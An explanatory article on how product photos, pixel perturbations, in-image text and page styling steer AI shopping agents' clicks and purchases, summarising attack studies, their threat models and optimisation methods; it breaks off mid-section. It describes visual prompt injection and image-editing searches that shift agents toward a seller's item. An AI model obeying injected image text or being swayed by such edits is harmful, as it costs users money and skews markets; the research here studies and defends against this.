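# How images can steer AI agents that click, recommend and buy

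## How does an AI agent get from a picture to a purchase?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. That text may describe a photograph, or it may be a command to click or buy, which other software can carry out. An agent is a VLM placed in a loop that observes a web page, picks an action and carries it out for a user. Developers advertise shopping as one use, in which the agent goes through a page of search results, compares the items and puts one in the cart. The agent's input includes photographs supplied by people who want the agent to choose their item. Experiments have found that altering a photo can change the agent's choice, whether a shopper would see and accept the alteration or could not see it at all.

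In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer browsing agents to the public. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote browser, available on most paid plans, that reads pages, clicks, fills in forms and asks for confirmation before a payment. It does not specify whether the model receives screenshots. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists both page text and screenshots among the things that can enter the model's context. An earlier OpenAI product, since withdrawn, used screenshots to "see" pages, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome on all its paid plans, and *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists one browser permission for reading page text and another for clicking, typing and taking screenshots. Google's auto browse compares products and fills carts, and it may hand the final payment back to the user. Google's *Ask Gemini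 in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* does not specify whether the model works from screenshots, text or both.

In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Much AI shopping probably still stops at a recommendation, which a picture can also influence.

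### From the page to the click

Suppose a user asks an agent for a white ceramic table lamp under $60, and a shop's results page shows five that qualify. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the WebMIRAGE attack, divides the agent's work into four stages: building an observation, querying the model, extracting a command and executing it.

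The observation usually consists of a screenshot and a list of candidates, the items or page elements the agent can choose from. The agent's software produces both after the browser renders the page, and it gives each candidate a label, such as a number. Some agents draw the numbers in boxes on the screenshot. Others collect the candidates from the page's code or its accessibility tree (the structured outline that browsers prepare for screen readers) and pass them to the model as text.

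Software first resizes the screenshot and cuts it into small squares called patches. An encoder then turns the patches into embeddings, lists of numbers that the model uses to represent the content of an image or text. Patch sizes differ from model to model, but a screenshot of 1440 by 900 pixels cut into squares 30 pixels wide would produce 1,440 patches. A lamp photo 240 pixels square would fill 64 of them, a little over 4% of the total. As the model writes its answer, a mechanism called attention assigns a weight to every piece of the input, image or text, which determines how much that piece contributes to the next word. A photo with 4% of the patches can receive more or less than 4% of the weight. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this.

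The model then answers in ordinary prose, which might say that lamp 3 fits the request and end with a command to click element 3. The agent's software uses fixed rules to find the command, discards the explanation, looks up label 3 in its list and has the browser click the matching element. A new page loads and the loop repeats, through the product page and the cart to the checkout. The agent compares the lamps early in this process, and once it has opened one lamp's page, the remaining steps mostly lead to buying that lamp.

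A label applies to only one rendering of the page. If the shop later reorders its results, label 3 may point to a different lamp, and an image that only made the model write "click 3" would then promote a competitor. An attacker therefore needs the model to pick the intended item wherever it appears on the page.

The tools the three companies sell to developers work in much the same way, though often without a list of candidates. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop in which the model receives a screenshot, returns actions such as clicks, scrolling or typing, and then receives a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives an example click as a pair of screen coordinates, and Google's *Computer use* describes the same kind of output for its own model. A point on the screen links the model's answer to the item, so the model has to find the lamp in the picture before it can click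 it.

### What the agent reads besides the picture

The screenshot is only one of the agent's sources of information. The page text gives the title, price and rating of each lamp, and the accessibility tree may repeat them. Some agents also receive captions. In VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites on which Han and colleagues ran some of their tests, a separate captioning model describes each image, and the agent receives the description as text. A photo can therefore influence such an agent through both its pixels and its caption.

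Some agents may be able to shop without using the photo. OpenAI also lets developers have the model write short scripts that inspect the page's code. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that some websites provide tools ChatGPT can use directly, with ordinary browsing as a fallback. Google's *The new era of browsing* announced support in Chrome for a common standard for purchases by agents, which Google developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target. An agent that buys through such a channel could choose a lamp from structured data without loading its picture.

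An experiment that shows a model only images may therefore overstate a photo's influence in a shop that also shows prices and reviews. But Han and colleagues note that on visually rich pages, even agents that draw their candidates from the page's code rely on the screenshot to tell those candidates apart. If five lamps have similar titles and prices, the photos are much of what distinguishes them.

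### Who controls the images on a page

A seller on a marketplace controls the product photo and little else about how the page looks. Seip and Hein base their threat model on a third-party seller who can alter one image on a trusted site and knows roughly how the site arranges its grid, but cannot choose the photo's position or the rival products beside it. Someone who rents out rooms on a booking platform, or a tutor with a profile picture, is in the same position. Such people often write their own descriptions too, but experiments on images usually keep the text fixed to isolate the picture's effect.

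Advertisers buy space on other people's web pages, so they can put an image, text and a link in front of an agent that was looking for something else. Han and colleagues review earlier attacks that used advertisements and pop-ups. Ordinary visitors can also add some content to a page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists user reviews and third-party frames among the places where malicious instructions can appear.

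The site owner controls the order of results, the size of the thumbnails, the badges, the code and every pixel of the rendered page. The owner can also block agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents, and OpenAI acknowledges that each website decides whether to admit its cloud browser.

These differences affect how much an experiment proves. WebInject, one of the earlier attacks that Han and colleagues describe, alters pixels across the whole page. Only the site owner, or an intruder with the owner's powers, could do that, and an owner who wants to sell a particular lamp can list it first instead. Any seller on the platform can use an attack that needs only one product photo. Such an attack also gets past a common safeguard, limiting the agent to a list of trusted sites, because the shop itself is legitimate.

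### Three kinds of change

A plausible edit is a visible change to an image, such as its lighting or background, that a person would treat as ordinary presentation. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) studies these edits and requires that the item itself stay the same, since a procedure that was free to change a lamp, for example, could raise the score by showing a better lamp. Sellers can make plausible edits without intending to deceive. A seller who tries several flattering photographs and keeps whichever sells best may end up with the images that agents prefer, without knowing that some of the customers are agents.

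A perturbation is a pattern of small pixel changes meant to alter a model's output. The attacker computes it by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in whatever direction makes the wanted output more likely, and the resulting pattern means nothing to a person. Researchers limit how much any colour value may change, and they call this limit the perturbation budget, written ε. Images commonly store each pixel's red, green and blue values as numbers from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 200 can change to anything from 192 to 208, a shift of at most about 3% of the scale. Seip and Hein chose this budget because they judged that people would either miss the change or take the result for a low-quality image. Han and colleagues allowed 16/255.

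Words in a picture can steer an agent because its model can read them. Visual prompt injection is text placed in an image or on screen that the agent obeys as an instruction, such as a line across a lamp photo telling it to ignore the other products. A printed "best seller" badge is a borderline case because it makes a claim rather than giving an order. People can usually see such text, though an attacker may make it faint or tiny.

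OpenAI tells developers that instructions found on screen never count as the user's permission, and that the agent should stop and ask when it meets something suspicious. That rule is aimed at words, so it doesn't apply to a photo of a lamp in warmer light, which contains no instruction for the agent to refuse.

### Swaying a preference and breaking a condition

An altered photo can shift the agent's preference among lamps that fit the request, so that it buys one white ceramic lamp under $60 instead of another. It can also make the agent break a condition the user stated, by buying a black lamp or one that costs $90.

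A broken condition is easier to catch than a shifted preference. Software can compare the price in the cart with the limit in the request, and a user who has to confirm the payment has a fair chance of noticing. When only the preference has shifted, the confirmation message describes a lamp that meets every condition, and the user approves it. Seip and Hein similarly point out that an automatic filter that looks for harmful acts is unlikely to flag a purchase, because buying a product is harmless.

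Even so, the user may pay $58 where an unaltered page would have led to an equally good lamp for $30. Across many purchases, sales move towards sellers who have tuned their pictures, whatever the merit of their goods, and this pattern is visible only in aggregate. Restraint can even help an attacker. Han and colleagues separately record how often an agent picks the altered item when it is irrelevant to the request, and they treat a low figure as a sign of a better attack.

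### How researchers count success

The selection rate is the share of trials in which the agent chooses a given item. The clean baseline is that item's selection rate before anyone alters its image. If an agent always picks exactly one of five items, the five rates add up to 100%, so they average 20%, and each item's baseline is about 20% when all five are equally attractive. If altering a lamp's image raises its rate from 20% to 40%, its chances have doubled, a gain of 20 percentage points. Only half of those selections can be credited to the alteration, because the agent would have chosen the lamp in about 20% of trials anyway. The average baseline falls as the number of items grows, from 50% with two items to 12.5% with eight.

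Similar averages can hide different behavior. Seip and Hein report that one open model, Qwen3-VL, had an average baseline of 19.5% before any attack, with a spread of 10.7 points, so it chose some products much more often than others. When the same model had to return only an action, with no written reasoning, the baseline was 20.2% and the spread was zero. An agent that always clicked the same slot, regardless of the product in it, would produce that pattern as the products rotated through the grid.

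The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, but each study defines the rate in its own way. Han and colleagues count only trials in which the agent chose a different item on the clean page, and they require the browser to carry out the click. In the lamp example, the agent picks the target lamp in 20 of 100 trials with the clean photo and in 40 with the altered one. If it still picks the lamp in all of the original 20, the alteration has changed its choice in 20 of the other 80, a success rate of 25%. The same result can therefore be reported as a selection rate of 40% or an attack success rate of 25%, so readers need to know what each study counted before comparing figures.

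Studies also differ in how much access to the model they give the attacker. White-box access lets the attacker inspect the model's internals and calculate how each pixel affects the output, while black-box access provides only the model's answers. Anyone can get white-box access to a model that its developer has published for download, and Seip and Hein point out that several such models are good at operating computers and have licences that permit commercial use. The access matters while the attacker is preparing the image. In Han and colleagues' set-up, the attacker studies a copy of the model and the agent's code beforehand, then finalises the image and has no contact with the agent that later sees it.

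The makers of the leading commercial models keep the internals secret. An attacker can still optimise an image on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also affects other models. Plausible edits require less access. The procedure of Cherep and colleagues uses only the choices and comments that a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, returns when it compares two pictures, which any paying customer can obtain.

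## Which ordinary photo edits make an agent prefer the same item?

The main evidence on plausible edits comes from *Visual Persuasion*. Cherep and colleagues used an image-editing model to restyle photos of products, houses, hotels and job candidates, then asked nine VLMs to choose between pairs of pictures. One edit, prompted by a short request for a more appealing photo, raised the photo's selection rate by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Further rounds of editing, guided by a model's comments, often added another 10 to 30 points. These gains are harder to interpret because some of the edits added things a buyer has good reason to want, such as an outdoor kitchen or a swimming pool.

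### Inferring a preference from choices

Economists often work out what people value by watching what they choose instead of asking them, an approach called revealed preference. Cherep and colleagues apply it to VLMs. They assume that, for a given task, each picture has a utility U, a number that stands for how strongly the model tends to choose it. Nobody can observe U directly, and the model need not compute anything of the kind. Researchers infer it from many choices between pairs, using the formula

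P(a beats b) = σ(U(a) − U(b))

Here P is the probability that the model picks picture a over picture b, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If two pictures have equal utility, each is picked half the time. As the gap in utility grows, the chance that the model picks the picture with higher utility approaches 100%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model and also use it to rank players from match results.

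Suppose a model picks each of two lamps half the time. One seller photographs their lamp again in warmer light, and it now wins 75 comparisons out of 100, which is odds of three to one. Solving the formula for the gap gives the natural logarithm of those odds, ln 3, or about 1.1. Gaps add up, so a second edit worth another 1.1 would raise the odds to nine to one, a win rate of 90%. The second edit is as strong as the first, but it raises the win rate by 15 percentage points instead of 25 because the photo was already winning most comparisons.

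A results page usually shows more than two lamps. Luce's choice rule extends the formula by giving each item a weight of e^U, and an item's chance is its weight divided by the total. If five lamps start equal, each has a weight of 1 and a chance of 20%. An edit worth ln 3 raises one lamp's weight to 3, so its chance becomes 3/(3 + 4) = 3/7, or about 43%, and each rival drops to about 14%. On a page of eight, the same edit would raise the lamp's chance from 12.5% to 30%. If all five sellers make equally good edits, every lamp returns to 20%.

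The rule assumes that the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is on the page. That can fail when some items are near-duplicates, because two almost identical lamps tend to take choices from each other more than from the rest. Cherep and colleagues tested only pairs, so the 43% is projected from those results. Using the rule on a full page has some precedent. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, fitted a version of it to three commercial models' choices among eight products in a mock online shop, with separate terms for price, rating, position and other features.

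### How the search for a better photo works

The search changes only the wording of an editing instruction. An image-editing model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (better known as Nano Banana), then applies the instruction to a photo and returns a new one. The first instruction is only to make the picture more appealing while keeping the product, house, hotel space or person unchanged. Cherep and colleagues call the result a zero-shot edit, referred to here as a "single edit".

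In the two methods that compare pictures, a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then chooses between two versions of the photo. It also explains what was wrong with the version it rejected and what would have reversed its choice. A language model turns those comments into a new editing instruction, the editing model applies it, and the judge compares again.

The judge sees each pair in both orders, and its verdict counts only if it picks the same picture both times. If the search used only one order and the judge favored the first image, it could keep an edit merely because the new photo came first. In *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026), VLM judges picked the best of several generated images. A small judge with 4 billion parameters chose the first image in 49% of calls, when chance would give 28%, and reordering the images changed its choice on 60% of prompts.

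Cherep and colleagues compared three versions of the search:

- **VisualTextGrad (VTG)** adapts TextGrad, an earlier method for improving text. A critic comments on the current editing instruction and its context, and the method revises the instruction accordingly. It doesn't check whether the new photo beats the old one, so a bad revision can stand.
- **VisualFeedbackDescent (VFD)** keeps the best photo so far and tests one new photo against it in each round. If the new photo wins, it becomes the one to beat. If it loses, the method stores the judge's comments for the next attempt, and it stops after repeated failures.
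- **Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO)**, which the paper introduces, keeps two rival photos. Three judges, all the same model with differently worded roles, vote between them. The method then generates three replacements for the loser and runs a contest to select one. It stops when the votes are close to even.

VFD builds on *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), which explains why comments help. A verdict without a comment carries at most one bit of information, that the photo lost. It doesn't indicate which edit to try next, whereas a comment that the background looks empty suggests one. *Feedback Descent* tests the idea on computer-drawn pictures of unicorns, robots, mushrooms and skylines. After five rounds, its method matched or beat direct prompting in every combination of subject and style, even when the direct prompt included the judge's criteria. The paper also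 notes that its method keeps a record of earlier comparisons, while TextGrad works only from the latest version.

Each search could run for 10 to 30 rounds. VTG had no rule for stopping early, so it always used all 30. VFD averaged 24.9 rounds and CVPO averaged 17.4, but CVPO makes several images per round, or roughly 50 images for each starting photo. Across the whole study, Cherep and colleagues generated more than 125,000 images and made over 1.8 million requests to models. A seller promoting one lamp would need a tiny fraction of that, and a single edit needs no search.

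### What the nine models chose

The study used 100 starting images for each of its four tasks. The products came from 20 popular categories in an Amazon dataset. The houses were all priced within half a standard deviation of their dataset's mean, to keep them roughly comparable. The hotel pictures showed rooms and lobbies, and the job candidates were people made by an image generator. Before the experiment, Cherep and colleagues passed every image through Nano Banana to enlarge it and make it square. The "originals" had therefore been through the same editing model as the edited versions, which makes it less likely that the VLMs were simply responding to sharper or more machine-made pictures.

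Each VLM received two pictures and a sentence that gave it a role, such as a shopping agent choosing for a user, but no prices, reviews or descriptions. The two pictures always showed different items, so an edited backpack was compared with another backpack, never with its own original. Comparisons mixed original photos, photos with a single edit and final optimised photos. Choosing at random would give a selection rate of 50%.

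These are the selection rates for the photos in the CVPO runs, averaged over the four tasks:

| Model | Original | Single edit | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22.4% | 57.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 56.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.5% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0% | 54.4% | 70.2% |
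| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.4% | 56.4% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 53.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6% | 56.8% | 67.3% |

The edits shifted all nine models' choices toward the optimised photos by similar amounts. Even GPT-5.2, the least affected, chose optimised photos about twice as often as originals. Most of the gain came from the single edit, which anyone with an image editor could make without knowing anything about the agent. All nine models predate the paper's first appearance in February 2026, so they are an older generation than the agents on sale at the end of the year.

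Gemini 3 Flash did all the judging during the search, but the resulting photos also influenced other models. They shifted Qwen3-VL's preferences by 51 points, compared with 46 for Gemini, and GPT-4o's by about as much as Gemini's. A seller could apparently tune a photo on one company's model and influence agents that run on another's. This transfer is easier to achieve than transfer of pixel noise, because the edits are visible and every model can recognise features such as a tidy living room.

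Each rate in the table averages over different kinds of opponent, so the 72.3% for Gemini 3 Flash is not the rate at which an optimised photo beats an original. Putting it into the formula for utility gaps would give the wrong answer.

The analysis also leaves out pairs on which a model changed its answer when the order changed. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs, each with one edited photo and one original. It picks the edited photo in both orders in 45 pairs, picks the original in both orders in 15, and switches in the remaining 40. Without those 40, the edited photo wins 45 of 60, or 75%. But a shopper's agent sees only one order. If the edited photo gets the favourable position half the time, it wins another 20 of the 40, for a total of 65%, which is still an advantage but a smaller one. Seo also found that, with a larger judge that had almost no position bias, a filter based on agreement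 across orders mostly discarded good decisions.

Cherep and colleagues also compared the final photos from the three methods with one another:

| Model | VTG | VFD | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 13.1% | 60.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8% | 58.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 19.0% | 56.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 60.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 56.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 61.7% | 72.6% |
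| GPT-5.2 | 21.0% | 62.8% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.4% | 67.6% | 53.7% |

CVPO's photos did best with seven of the nine models, though their lead over VFD's with GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant. VFD's photos did best with the two Claude models, clearly with Haiku but within the margin of error with Sonnet. As the earlier table shows, both Claude models still strongly preferred edited photos to originals, and the edits shifted their choices more than they shifted GPT-5.2's.

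VTG came last with every model, probably because it never compares one photo with another. Its photos still clearly beat the originals, and even the single edits, when the opponents were other photos from the VTG runs. Any of the three methods would help a seller whose rivals had done nothing, but the choice between them would start to matter once the rivals were optimising too. CVPO still led VFD, though by less, when Cherep and colleagues allowed it only one new candidate per round, so the extra images explain only part of its advantage.

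### What the successful edits had in common

Cherep and colleagues built an automated interpretability pipeline to find out what the search had changed. A VLM first described the visible differences between each original image and its final version. The pipeline then converted these descriptions into embeddings, grouped similar ones, and used a language model to summarise each group. It kept merging groups and summarising their summaries until a few themes covered all 100 images in a task.

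Product edits usually replaced a plain background with a lived-in setting, such as a kitchen, a garden or a furnished room. They added plants, textiles, laptops and cookware, used early-evening light, and often included a hand or a person. Some showed the product open, such as a wallet with cards and cash inside.

The edits changed house photos from daylight to dusk, with purple skies and lit windows. They made lawns greener and flower beds fuller, added patios, pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens, and removed power lines, parked vehicles and signs. In hotel rooms and lobbies, they added warm lighting, velvet chairs, marble tables, walls of living plants and well-dressed guests. They replaced job candidates' casual clothes with suits, made the candidates smile and look at the camera, and placed them in an office or in front of a city skyline. They also cropped full-length pictures to the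 head and shoulders.

All three methods arrived at similar themes, which Cherep and colleagues take as a sign that the preferences are stable properties of the models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every method used the same editing model and the instructions for each task named much the same things to change, including decor for hotels, landscaping for houses and clothing for people. CVPO's instructions also discouraged small, superficial adjustments. A search that starts from such instructions will probably produce new furniture and clothes, whether or not those changes affect the models' choices most. A list of differences between two photos also doesn't show which differences affected the choice.

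To test more directly whether the CVPO themes were incidental, Cherep and colleagues wrote them into one editing instruction for each task and applied it in a single step, with no search. They call this prompt distillation. If the themes were incidental, the edited photos should have done no better than ordinary single edits. For houses and hotels, they came closer to the fully optimised photos than ordinary single edits did. For job candidates, they did slightly better than the optimised photos, but for products they did worse than ordinary single edits.

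The pattern was similar on 20 new images per task that were not used in the search, and the themes produced a significant improvement in three of the four tasks. Cherep and colleagues suspected that products as different as backpacks and beds needed different advice, so they extracted themes for each product category separately and tested them on new images. The selection rate was 35.9% for originals, 55.9% for ordinary single edits and 59.2% for themed edits. The researchers treat this as strong support for the explanation. But the 3.3-point difference between the two kinds of edit has a p-value of about 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the category themes may add little for products. The evidence for the 20-point gain from an ordinary single edit is much stronger.

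These tests show that the themes can work as recipes. A seller could copy the list for houses and skip the search, so the method takes less work and non-specialists could use it. But each recipe applied all its themes together. If a hotel lobby gains plants, gold columns, amber light and a pianist in the same edit, nobody can tell how much the light contributed.

### Could the agents be right to prefer the edited photos?

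The strength of the result depends on whether the edits changed only presentation. In a lay summary of the paper, Cherep and colleagues say their system changes lighting, background or styling "but never the actual object". Many of the themes go further than that. A house buyer pays for the pool, the siding and the garage door, and better armchairs make a hotel room more comfortable. VFD's hotel edits also added fireplaces, floor-to-ceiling windows and skyline views, any of which could justify a higher price. An agent that picks the better-equipped option may be doing what its user would want.

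California law makes a similar distinction. Since January 1, 2026, real estate professionals in the state have had to disclose digitally altered listing photos, according to Inman's *What you should know about California's new listing photo law* (2026). Inman's examples of common edits include brighter skies, added grass, missing utility poles and virtual furniture, which closely match what the search found. The law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 723* (2025), covers adding or removing furniture, landscaping, flooring, paint colour, utility poles and views through windows. It exempts changes to lighting, colour, angle, cropping and exposure if they do not alter how the property is represented. An advertisement with a photo covered by the law must say that the image is altered and link to the original, according to the California Department of Real Estate's *Real Estate-Related 2025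 End-of-Year Chaptered Bill Summaries*.

By that standard, a seller's agent would have to disclose the alterations in four of CVPO's five themes for houses: new patios and pools, planting, changes to the exterior, and the removal of power lines. The fifth, the move to twilight, is mainly a matter of lighting, though it can also change the sky and turn on lamps. The statute covers only advertisements for the sale of real estate, but the distinction is useful for the other tasks too. In a photo of a hotel lobby, for example, it separates amber light, which is presentation, from a marble table, which may not be there when the guest arrives.

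A recruiter might reasonably take a job candidate's suit as a sign that they prepared for the interview, but a suit added by software shows nothing about the candidate. VFD's edits also sometimes replaced traditional clothing with business dress and changed the texture of a person's hair. A model that rewards those changes may be favouring some groups of applicants over others, which would be a problem even if an employer considered formal dress relevant. The candidates had no résumés, so the VLMs could judge them only on appearance.

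Cherep and colleagues partly accept the objection when they discuss the paper's limitations. They required each edit to preserve the core object or scene, but they acknowledge that an edit could still change minor amenities, which would make the agent's choice partly rational. They say it is difficult to measure how rational the choice would then be. They reply that sellers can change these features in a photo and might well do so on real platforms, so it makes sense to count them as part of the presentation.

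The reply works for manipulation, because a seller who adds a nonexistent pool to a photo leaves the agent's user worse off, even if wanting a pool is sensible. It works less well as evidence about the models' tastes, since the agent may share its user's values and have been given false information. An agent that falls for invented pools needs a way to check photos against other records, but fact-checking would not fix an agent that pays more for the same lamp in warmer light.

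Cherep and colleagues asked people to match each original image to its final CVPO version. Both raters got the match wrong for only 11 of the 400 pairs, 10 of them pictures of people, so the main objects evidently remained recognisable. But this doesn't establish that the edits left the item unchanged, because someone could match a house to its earlier photo by the roof and windows even if the edit had added a pool.

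Products offer the best evidence that presentation alone has an effect. A lamp is the same whether it is shown on a side table in a furnished room or on a white background, and the buyer knows that the table is not included. Yet one edit raised the selection rate of new product photos by 20 points. A little of that gain could be rational, because a room shows how large the lamp is and an open wallet shows how many cards it holds. Some VFD edits also went beyond staging by altering a product's material or adding promotional text. Such information seems unlikely to explain most of a 20-point shift across 20 kinds of product, but the study did not separate its effect from the rest.

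People's choices shifted in the same direction in smaller experiments. This makes the models' preferences less strange, but photos can mislead people too.

### What a cleaner test would need

The simplest improvement would be to test one kind of change at a time. Researchers could relight a hotel room without touching its furniture, then replace the furniture under the original light, and compare the gains. If relighting alone produced most of the effect, the objection would be much weaker. The California law's list of exempt adjustments would be a reasonable place to start when deciding which edits count as presentation.

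The agent should also have the facts in writing, which could mean giving every house the same complete list of amenities and a note that the garden furniture is not part of the sale. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, used this kind of control in a shopping experiment. When two products had the same price and rating, the effects of price largely disappeared, which suggested that the agents had been responding to price itself rather than something associated with it. In a photo experiment, if the facts match and the agent still prefers the house with the edited photo, the photo must have caused the preference.

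*PopResume* (2026) comes close to that design for job candidates. It had VLMs score résumés with and without a synthetic profile photo. In 8 of 20 pairs of cases, adding the photo noticeably increased the direct influence of demographic attributes on the score. Because the written résumé stayed the same, the applicant's qualifications can't explain the difference. A test of plausible edits would compare two photos of the same applicant, one in a sweater and one in a suit.

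Users also tend to want something specific, whereas the VLMs in *Visual Persuasion* were told only to recommend the better option. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) found that, in 90% to 96% of cases, three commercial models given a specific need chose the one product on a shelf that met it. An attractive photo may therefore have little effect when only one product fits the request. It would have more when several fit, as with the five white lamps under $60, so a test should include both situations.

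The most telling experiment would have an objectively wrong answer. Allouah and colleagues showed agents several listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, so picking any other was a mistake. GPT-4.1 made that mistake about 9% of the time. Researchers could repeat the test with a better photo on a more expensive copy of the lamp, while clearly stating that the lamps were the same. If the error rate rose from 9% to 30%, the photo would have caused the extra 21 percentage points, and the buyer would get nothing in return for the higher price.

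Varying the price would then show how much more an agent will pay for the same item because of the edited photo. Allouah and colleagues did this for customer ratings and estimated that if a product's rating rose by a tenth of a star, its seller could raise the price by about a quarter and agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash would buy it just as often. The possible increase was about a third for Claude Sonnet 4 and 67% for GPT-4.1. The same calculation for a warmer photo of an unchanged lamp would estimate the user's loss in dollars.

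## Do colour, size and position on the page change what agents click?

The models in *Visual Persuasion* compared two pictures with nothing around them. On a shop's results page, each photo sits in a box, called a card, that also holds the item's title, price and rating. Experiments have found that the card's colour, size and position can all change what an agent clicks. Position has the largest effect, coloured backgrounds usually attract more clicks, and the evidence on size is weaker.

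### Changing the styling and nothing else

A web page's code keeps content largely separate from appearance. The HTML holds the text, links and images, while the CSS, a set of styling rules, controls colours, fonts, sizes and layout. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this separation to test the effect of appearance alone. They saved copies of five real pages (laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news stories on NPR), made the first item on each page the target, and changed only its CSS. The title, price and photo stayed the same, so a better offer could not explain any change in how often agents clicked the item.

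The researchers made 48 variants of eight kinds: background colour, text colour, typeface, font size, card size, sharpness, order in the list, and position elsewhere on the page, such as a sidebar. Four agents viewed each page through a window 1,200 pixels high and could scroll before clicking the item they judged best. Three ran on small open models (UI-TARS, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V), and the fourth was OpenAI's computer-use agent. They ran 50 trials of each variant.

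The target click rate, or the target's selection rate, is the share of trials in which the agent clicks inside the target's card. The target mention rate is the share in which the agent's written reasoning names or clearly describes the target, as judged by a second language model. The agents had instructions to list the items on screen before acting, so a low mention rate probably means that the target was out of view or unreadable. A high mention rate with a low click rate means that the agent noticed the target but did not click it.

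### Colour and size

These are some of the click rates, averaged over the sites:

| Version of the target | UI-TARS | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.1V | OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.6% | 32.0% | 28.0% | 36.4% |
| Agent's best background colour | 36.3% | 61.0% | 77.0% | 49.6% |
| Last in the list | 11.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| In a sidebar | 6.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% | 5.5% |

Across seven background colours, the average gain was 11.7 percentage points. The second row of the table shows larger gains because it uses each agent's best colour, chosen after the results were known. That colour was green for Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V, orange for OpenAI's agent and blue for UI-TARS. One shade of purple raised the click rate of OpenAI's agent to 44.5% and cut GLM-4.1V's to 6%, so a site owner could not safely choose a colour without knowing which agents visit.

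Enlarging the card to 1.2 or 1.5 times its original size gave click rates 12 and 20 points higher than shrinking it to 0.8 times. Qwen3-VL probably accounts for much of this, since it clicked the smallest card in 10% of trials and the largest in 68%. UI-TARS clicked the shrunken card more often than the original. Across all the results, neither enlargement changed the click rate significantly compared with the original size (p = 0.12 and 0.08), whereas six of the seven background colours did.

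Yu and colleagues conclude that typefaces and text colours have only minor effects. Several passed the 0.05 significance threshold, but so did a near-black text colour almost identical to the one most of the sites already used. With about 50 variants, two or three would pass by chance, so some of the weaker results are probably noise. The study also tested only one target per site, always the item at the top. A coloured background might have a larger or smaller effect on an item further down.

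### The best place on the page depends on the model

Moving the target to the end of the list reduced clicks for all four agents. OpenAI's agent mentioned it in 14.8% of trials, down from 64.8%, so it had usually made its choice without considering the item. When the target moved to the page header, GLM-4.1V often noticed it without choosing it, mentioning it in 92% of trials but clicking it in only 14%, half its original click rate. The sidebar result is less certain than it looks in the table (p = 0.28), perhaps because some layouts did not suit every site.

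Because the target started in first place, this experiment could show only what an item loses by moving. Allouah and colleagues instead shuffled eight products at random over a grid of two rows and four columns. The factors below follow from their estimates and show how much each place in the top row multiplies an item's odds, compared with the bottom right corner:

| Place in the top row | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
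|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| Second | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Third | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Fourth | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lamp 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same lamp about 22% of the time in the second position of the top row. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less likely to choose a product in that position than in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top left. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

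Position bias occurs even without vision. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a text-only list, the order still affected the agent's choice, and telling the agent to ignore position helped little. In their paper, last revised in December 2025, they report that the biases vary between versions of a model as well as between companies. In a later poster featuring GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, they again report position effects that differ between models.

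Position can be worth much less when the products are nearly identical. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models text descriptions of two matched products and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price to highly price-sensitive models, 14% to GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% to two small models whose choices barely changed with price. A price difference between two matched products is easy to spot and can quickly outweigh the order. But when Buecheler and colleagues showed the products as images, the order decided nearly every choice, and they could not measure how much a visual cue was worth.

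### Separating the label from the position

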